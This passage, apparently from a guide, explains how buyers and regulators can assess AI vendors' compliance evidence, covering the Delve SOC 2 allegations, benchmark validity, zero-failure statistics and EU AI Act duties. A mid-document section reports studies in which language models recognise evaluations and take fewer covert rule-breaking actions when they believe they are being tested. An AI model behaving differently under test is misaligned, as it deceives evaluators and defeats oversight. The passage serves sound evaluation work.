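Delve denied the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also says that overlapping language is normal because many customers adopt the same set of controls, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies are starting points for customers to edit.

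A shared set of controls would explain why hundreds of reports list the same controls, but not why they give the same test results. Delve's stronger defence is that the files were drafts, since an auditor could have replaced the placeholder results after doing the work. But Delve also says that customers receive a draft report before the auditor tests anything. If that draft already says "no exceptions noted", a hurried auditor could leave the wording unchanged without doing the tests. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would settle much of the dispute.

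About two weeks after the accusations, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering customers free repeat audits, and halting any automation that interacted with audits. He also alleged that an attacker had become a customer under false pretences and stolen internal data for a smear campaign. Kaushik thus treated the spreadsheet as genuine, although he maintained that the posts also contained fabricated claims. Delve has since left Y Combinator, its startup investor. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), calls this a removal, while one founder described it as "parting ways".

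These events show that draft reports leaked and that Delve found fault with parts of its process and some of its audit firms, but not that any auditor signed a report without testing the controls. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) rightly concludes only that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that don't reflect real testing.

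A doubtful report also doesn't prove that a company's security is bad. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), published by one of Delve's customers a day after the accusations, states that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be true, but customers had wanted a SOC 2 report so that they wouldn't have to rely on the company's own statements. A buyer in this position should ask for a new examination by a different auditor and, in the meantime, for the records themselves.

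Asking for records can catch a false answer sooner than asking more questions. DeepDelver recounts that Delve's software answered about 70% of one buyer questionnaire, partly from policies describing security measures that the author's company had never taken. Some buyers accepted such answers without checking them. The company got into difficulty when others asked for the report of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into its systems), because nobody had carried one out.

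### The same checks for a safety evaluation

A test report from Odell has no accountant's opinion, so the hospital has to do more of the checking itself. It can start by checking which version Odell tested. The report should identify the model, instructions, filters and cut-off, and the hospital should compare these with the settings in its contract. If Odell tested with a cut-off of 35 and the hospital's recruiters use 50, the 3.1% error rate doesn't apply to them.

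The hospital then asks when Odell set the limit and requests a record of the date that Odell couldn't easily rewrite, such as a dated email to a customer. A date typed into the report is weaker evidence. The hospital should also ask where the test cases came from and read about 20 of them. Someone who reads nursing applications every week will quickly notice if the test CVs are all two tidy pages long, with no scans, gaps or spelling mistakes.

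Testers described as independent may not be fully independent. Odell will usually pay them, which is unavoidable, but the hospital can ask who chose the tests, how long the testers had, and whether Odell could stop them from reporting a failure.

Missing results are the easiest fault to overlook, because the results that are reported can all be correct. Odell's test plan has seven limits. If the hospital receives six results, all passes, the missing one may be the test of whether recruiters notice planted mistakes, which Odell failed the first time. The hospital should request the plan along with the results and check one against the other line by line. It should also ask how many cases Odell excluded. Odell could have a good reason to drop 20 unreadable scans from the test, but nurses will still send unreadable scans when they use the system.

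### Benchmarks that don't measure what their names suggest

Vendors often supplement their own tests with a well-known benchmark. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. About half were designed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition.

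A buyer should be wary of a claim that one model is "safer" because it scored 91% and another scored 89%. On a 500-question test, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference were real, the questions might measure how often a model refuses requests, which is only one part of being safe.

Scoring rules can also go wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examines tests of AI agents. One test, τ-bench, simulates customer service and includes some requests that the agent should not fulfil. The scoring software counted these tasks as successes if the agent left the customer's records unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

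Odell's support chatbot could get a similarly misleading result. If a tester counts only improper refunds, a chatbot that never answers gets a perfect score. The hospital or shop should ask for a measure of usefulness from the same run, such as the share of legitimate requests the chatbot handled correctly.

### Models that recognise a test

A well-designed test can still mislead if the model behaves differently during the test than in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models can tell the two apart. The study collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.83 means that, given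 one random transcript of each kind, the model would assign the higher probability to the one from a test about 83% of the time.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it doesn't always. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

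Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date, but the problem remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes models as increasingly able to tell tests from real use.

Whether a model can tell it is being tested matters more for some of Odell's tests than others. A model asked to read a French diploma has no obvious reason to read it better in a test. But it may well recognise a test that offers it a blatant opportunity to misbehave, or that shows it two identical CVs with different names in the same request. Odell can make recognition harder by using real applications, submitting each CV separately and removing giveaways such as "Test Candidate 17". It can also mix test cases into ordinary work, as long as it keeps them out of real hiring decisions. None of this guarantees that the model won't notice, so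 a buyer should give more weight to tests whose cases look like the buyer's own daily work.

### What no failures in 300 attempts means

Suppose Odell reports that testers made 300 attempts to get another customer's order details out of the support chatbot, and that every attempt failed. A salesperson might summarise this as "zero leaks". To find out what the result actually rules out, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

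(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%.

At 95% confidence, the test is therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. (The Wilson interval that Odell uses elsewhere puts the upper end at about 1.3%, because it is a slightly more cautious method.)

A leak rate of 1% would mean 10,000 leaks over a million similar conversations. That is the upper end of what the test allows. The true number could be as low as zero, and the hospital can't narrow it down from this test. To bring the limit down to ten leaks in a million conversations, Odell would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

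The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers wrote 30 questions and sent each one ten times, and the chatbot always treated the same question in the same way, the test would contain only 30 independent attempts and the upper limit would be about 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every leak. If they overlook half of them, the upper limit doubles from 1% to 2%, or 20,000 leaks in a million conversations.

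The hardest assumption to satisfy is that real conversations are similar to the test conversations. Most customers ask where their parcel is and never try to steal data. If one conversation in 200 is an attack, a million conversations contain 5,000 attacks, and a 1% success rate would mean about 50 leaks. But the limit doesn't cover tricks that the testers missed, and if somebody posts one online, most attacks could succeed.

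The hospital's own trial has the same limitation. After Odell's fix, the chatbot answered none of the 100 medical questions in the trial, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. If patients ask 2,000 medical questions a year, the chatbot could answer up to 60 of those questions.

### Is compliance evidence mostly paperwork?

Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the industry has turned SOC 2 into "a checkbox exercise", though he notes that he hasn't verified the allegations against Delve. The incentives support his view. The vendor wants a report with no exceptions, the auditor wants to keep the vendor as a client, and a busy purchasing department wants a document it can file. All three can get what they want without anyone looking closely at the product. *The Delve Scandal*, by Lazzarotti, similarly warns buyers against treating a SOC 2 report as a box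 to tick when they manage suppliers.

The argument for the paperwork is that it forces companies to work differently. For example, Odell's engineers can no longer skip a release test, because the auditor reported two changes without results. Odell can also use the logs to find out which version scored a particular nurse, and the approvals to find out who approved that version. Linton told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about protecting customers' data see an auditor's findings as a chance to improve.

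The defence is convincing when the vendor can fail the examination. Odell's engineers have a reason to run the test on a busy Friday if an auditor might report an exception, but not if the vendor only has to sign a template. A buyer can find out which kind of examination a vendor had by asking what the vendor changed because of its last audit. If the vendor says nothing has needed changing for three years, it may be excellent, but the buyer should look at the auditor's tests before believing that.

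Even so, this argument supports change control, logging and accountability, but not product quality, as Odell's 20% limit for routine releases illustrates.

### Do attested companies have fewer incidents?

If attestation works, companies that have it should suffer fewer incidents than comparable companies without it. One case has attracted attention, but it can't settle whether they do. OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) records that attackers broke into the internal systems of Vercel, a web hosting company, in April 2026 after compromising an AI tool called Context.ai. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the security certifications of the company behind that tool. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, and companies with impeccable audits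 also get hacked, so the case doesn't show that Delve's customers had more incidents than others.

It would be difficult to compare security incidents fairly between companies with and without SOC 2 attestation. The reports are confidential, so a researcher can't easily obtain a list of attested companies and the exceptions their auditors found. Attested companies also tend to be larger, which makes them more attractive to attackers, and they may detect breaches that other companies miss because they keep better logs. Counting reported incidents could therefore make attestation look harmful even if it helped.

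Research on other schemes is mixed. The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic defences such as prompt software updates, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls probably explain part of the difference, because they stop common attacks. But careful organisations are also more likely to seek the certificate, so the figure doesn't measure the certificate's own effect.

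In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) used independent safety ratings to show that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. He argued that this happened because dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal and TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out.

The contrast suggests that what a certificate predicts depends on how hard it is for a bad company to get one. For SOC 2, that difficulty probably varies by auditor. A useful study would group companies by auditor and by the exceptions in their reports, then follow their insurance claims for several years. An insurer that collects SOC 2 reports from its customers already has much of the necessary data. The study would still miss most wrongful rejections, which rarely lead to a claim.

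## Keeping one set of evidence valid after release

The results in Odell's technical file are for one version of the ranking assistant, tested on one kind of applicant. Both the product and its use can change within months, after which the file no longer describes what any hospital uses.

### Why the evidence ages

The model's developer may retire the model, usually because it is selling a newer one. Odell changes the product itself about 120 times a year, rewording instructions and editing the diploma table. It may later add a tool, such as a connection to the French register of nurses. The way the product is used can also change while the software stays the same. If more applicants write their CVs with a chatbot, strong and weak applications will look more alike. A hospital may also start recruiting in a country whose diplomas Odell never tested.

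Small changes can add up unnoticed. If each of 120 changes in a year raised the rate of wrongful rejections by 0.02 percentage points, no practical test would detect any one of them, but together they would raise the rate from 3.1% to 5.5%, above Odell's limit.

### Substantial modifications and planned changes

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* defines this as a change after sale that the vendor did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. To qualify, the change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

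Whether an edit counts as a substantial modification doesn't depend on its size. In March 2028, Odell's engineer reworded the assistant's instructions, which raised wrongful rejections from 3.1% to 12%. Odell hadn't planned that increase, and it took the assistant far past the limit in the technical file, so the rewording was probably a substantial modification. If so, Odell was unknowingly selling a system that needed a new conformity assessment.

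Replacing the language model is a bigger change, but it may not count as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses a vendor that swaps the model behind a tool for screening job applicants. In CERRE's view, whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated the swap. The European Commission's *Recital 128* sounds stricter. It treats a system as new after any unplanned change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of software architecture.

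A vendor can avoid a new assessment by planning the change in advance, on the better reading of the Act, although no court has confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 43* explicitly exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the vendor determined the changes at the first assessment and documented them. Odell's assistant doesn't learn by itself, and one could argue that lawmakers would not have needed this rule if planning exempted every system. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes foreseen changes without mentioning learning, and Annex IV has a place in the technical file for planned changes to any system. CERRE likewise thinks that an update under a declared change plan would probably not be a substantial modification, in an example where the vendor recalibrates the system itself.

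Odell's plan might allow it to replace the model with a newer version from the same developer, for the same professions, if the new version meets all seven limits in the test plan. A change that misses a limit or adds a tool would fall outside the plan. An authority should give no weight to a plan that lets Odell change any component at any time, because Odell could not have assessed every change the plan allowed.

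Odell can also plan for changes that buyers make. If it tests the assistant at cut-offs from 30 to 40 and blocks any other setting, a hospital that moves the cut-off from 35 to 32 stays within the range Odell assessed.

The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE wrote in June 2026. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and don't count, and wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach, are among the members that supported the project or gave input. But CERRE also suggests that vendors periodically check whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. Odell can do this by comparing each year's version with the one it originally assessed, not just with the previous release.

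### Monitoring under Article 72

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, vendors must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies, so waiting for complaints isn't enough.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan in the technical file. The July amendments require it only to issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before Odell's duties begin. The European Parliament and Council say this lets vendors tailor monitoring to their own organisation. It will also make it harder for authorities to compare vendors' plans.

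Odell's plan needs at least two sources of data. One is the Monday check with 200 reference applications. If the scores move more than usual, the model, the instructions or the software has changed. This check would probably have exposed the March rewording within a week. It can't detect a change in the applicants, so Odell also needs data from real recruitment.

The hospital in Lyon has some of that data, because its recruiters read 20 randomly chosen low-scoring applications in each round. Suppose 200 of its 400 applications fall below the cut-off. About 4 of those 200 come from qualified nurses at the declared error rate, and about 14 do at a 12% error rate. A sample of 20 would include at least one qualified nurse 35% of the time at the declared rate and 78% at the higher rate, so the hospital can conclude little from finding one. If ten such hospitals send Odell their findings, Odell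 can expect about 4 wrongful rejections among 200 applications at the declared rate and about 14 at the higher rate. Odell should write this reporting into its contracts, because that difference is large enough to notice.

Where relevant, vendors must also analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system's estimate of a patient's risk sets the alarm threshold of another. An update that improves the first system can make the second, unchanged system less reliable.

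### Reporting serious incidents under Article 73

For a recruitment tool, the most likely kind of serious incident is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A 12% error rate that affected all applicants equally probably wouldn't be a serious incident, even if it badly harmed the nurses. But if the errors fell mainly on nurses of a particular ethnic origin, the assistant might be discriminating unlawfully, and Odell would have to report it.

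artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach that harms people in several EU countries. Every customer of an online product gets the same fault at the same time, so if Odell has hospitals in France, Belgium and Germany, it may have only two days.

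In a hypothetical case limited to France, a recruiter in Lyon notices on 12 June 2028 that the assistant has rejected several well-qualified nurses of North African origin. The 15-day reporting period may start that day, because the Act also counts from when the buyer becomes aware, "where applicable". If it does, and she tells Odell a week later, Odell has eight days left. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later. The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, but under the July amendments, vendors that the AI Office supervises report to the Office instead. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties to report incidents.

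Until Odell has informed the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Its engineers will want to restore the old instructions immediately, but Odell should first save the faulty version and its logs and inform the authority that same day. Meanwhile, the hospital can protect applicants without altering the system by no longer using the scores. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

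The Commission had to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025, but published only a draft that September. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. For example, similar reports from three vendors that use the same model would suggest that the model is the cause. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft requires buyers to report an incident themselves if the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours.

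The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is not entirely clear. The July amendments didn't postpone them, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applicable to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027 or August 2028, so it is hard to see which vendors could owe these reports earlier. Odell launched version 3.0 in January 2028, so both articles apply to it on either reading.

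### Deciding what to test again

Odell first has to know exactly what it is running, so it requests a named version of the model, never the developer's "latest", and stores the instructions, filters, diploma table and cut-off together under one version number. It also decides in advance which events trigger a retest.

| Event | What Odell tests |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Everything the model influences |
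| Reworded instructions | A comparison with the current version, then everything if scores move |
| A new tool, such as access to the register of nurses | Accuracy, faults and attacks through the tool |
| A new filter or cut-off | Wrongful rejections overall and by group, and harmless CVs that the filter blocks |
| A new country or profession | Everything, on new applications |
| An alarm from monitoring, or an incident | The measure that went wrong, then anything with the same cause |
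| A year since the last full test | Everything, even if nothing seems to have changed |

For reworded instructions, Odell no longer uses the routine test that the March change passed. Instead, it runs applications from 300 qualified nurses through the current and new versions, several times each, and counts how many cross the cut-off. Using the same applications for both versions detects smaller changes than using two separate samples would. The March rewording would have pushed about 27 of the 300 below the cut-off. If more than six (2%) cross it, Odell runs the full test. Its contract with the hospital sets the same percentage threshold for giving advance notice of a change.

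CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which says that vendors need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect, even when the modification is substantial. With a language model, it is hard to know what a change doesn't affect. For example, a new filter for violent language could block the CV of a nurse who has treated gunshot wounds. Odell should therefore keep an old test result only if it can explain why the change could not have altered that result.

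Odell keeps one record for each change, with the reason, the old and new versions, the test results, the approval and the decision on whether the change was a substantial modification. The record also lists which buyers Odell told, and when. Odell puts a copy in the changes section of the technical file and keeps the original for its SOC 2 auditor.

### Using the same records for the AI Act and SOC 2

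An authority and an auditor can use many of the same records, but the auditor checks whether Odell did what it promised its customers. The authority considers the risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, regardless of those promises.

| Odell's record | AI Act | SOC 2 | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release test and approval | Articles 9 and 15 | CC8, change management | An auditor may accept a limit that is too loose to protect applicants |
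| List of risks | Article 9 | CC3, risk assessment | CC3 concerns risks to Odell's objectives, which may not include fair treatment of nurses |
| Monitoring results | Article 72 | CC7, detection, and PI1, processing integrity | Article 72 also covers performance at the hospital, which may be outside the SOC 2 system boundary |
| Incident log | Article 73 | CC7, incidents | CC7 focuses on security, so staff may leave out discrimination, while many security breaches need no report under Article 73 |
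| Automatic logs | Articles 12 and 19 | CC7 and PI1 | Six months can satisfy the Act, but a SOC 2 period may last twelve |
| Agreement with the developer | Article 25(4) | CC9, suppliers | A developer can protect data well and still refuse the access that Odell needs for testing |
| Test of whether recruiters notice mistakes | Article 14 | No direct match | An auditor has little reason to look at it unless Odell has promised effective oversight |

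Odell's auditor recorded an exception for an untested spelling correction that harmed nobody, but not for the March 2028 rewording. Odell can reduce the mismatch by promising customers the same 5% limit it uses in the technical file.

If Odell deletes logs after six months, an auditor who arrives in October 2028 can't check anything the logs recorded before April. Until the auditor's report is finished, Odell should keep the records the auditor will sample, and remove applicants' names where the auditor doesn't need them.

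### Replacing a retired model in 60 days

On 4 September 2028, the developer announces that it will retire the model behind the ranking assistant on 3 November. That is 60 days' notice, about as much as Anthropic gave for one of its models in September 2026. Odell wants to switch eight days before the retirement in case something goes wrong, and it has promised the hospital 30 days' notice of a new model. That leaves Odell only 22 days before it must announce the replacement.

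| Date in 2028 | What Odell does |
|---|---|
| 4 September | Pauses other changes and tells buyers that the model will retire |
| 5 to 8 September | Runs its test applications through the old model, saves the answers and asks the developer for the new model's documentation |
| 11 to 20 September | Adapts the instructions to the new model and runs the full test, which fails |
| 21 to 25 September | Corrects the instructions |
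| 26 September | Gives buyers 30 days' notice of the new model |
| 27 September to 6 October | Runs the full test again on applications it has held in reserve, and passes |
| 9 to 13 October | Updates the technical file and sends buyers the results and the new instructions for use |
| 16 to 25 October | Helps hospitals repeat their trials, then signs a new declaration and updates the EU database |
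| 26 October | Switches to the new model, as version 4.0 |
| 3 November | Loses access to the old model |

Saving the old model's answers is an early step because nobody can run that model after 3 November. If a nurse who was rejected in summer 2028 later sues, Odell can use those answers to show how the assistant treated comparable applications at the time.

In the first test, the new version wrongly rejects 44 of 1,000 qualified applicants. The 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 5.9%, which includes Odell's limit of 5%. The new model applies the "recent experience" criterion in Odell's instructions more strictly than the old one did, so nurses returning from parental leave score too low. Odell defines "recent" as within the last five years and tests again.

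The second test needs new applicants. In the hospital's trial, two recruiters found 120 qualified nurses in a week. At that pace, finding 1,000 would take more than eight weeks, nearly the whole notice period. Odell can meet the deadline only because it assessed a reserve set of applicants months earlier. On that set, the assistant wrongly rejects 33 of 1,000 qualified applicants (2.4% to 4.6%) and 12 of the 470 who trained outside the EU (1.5% to 4.4%), and both results pass.

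Odell also repeats the tests for differences between men and women, unstable scores, invented facts and hidden text, because the model affects all of these. It can keep the test result showing that its software deletes files on time. It is less clear whether Odell needs to repeat the test of whether recruiters notice mistakes. The screens are the same, but the new model may write more persuasive explanations, so Odell repeats the test with a few recruiters.

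In the last days before the switch, Odell could send a tenth of real applications through the new version. CERRE warns that such a trial might count as deploying the modified system, which could require a new conformity assessment first. Odell avoids most of that risk by scoring applications with the new version in the background, with the hospitals' agreement, and showing recruiters only the old scores.

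Odell has a good argument that the replacement is not a substantial modification, because its change plan covers a newer model from the same developer that meets all seven limits. It still repeats the conformity assessment, because the law is unsettled and Odell does the assessment itself. Repeating it adds little work beyond the tests, which Odell needed anyway. A vendor of a biometric system that needs assessment by a notified body would have much more reason to rely on its change plan, since an outside assessment could easily take longer than 60 days.

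Odell changes the error rate in the instructions for use from 3.1% to 3.3% and adds both the failed test and the successful one to the technical file. It also revises its list of risks, its monitoring plan and its SOC 2 system description. It doesn't need the authority's permission to switch.

The replacement starts in one SOC 2 period and finishes in the next, because the first ends on 30 September. The model described in the first report will no longer be in use when the hospital reads it, so Odell should disclose the replacement in that report. The next auditor may include the switch in the sample, and will want to see test results and an approval dated before 26 October.

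If the second test had also failed, Odell would have had about four weeks left and no unused applicants. It should then have told the hospitals to prepare to read every application themselves from 3 November, because releasing a version that had failed its test would have broken the AI Act and the promise in Odell's contracts.
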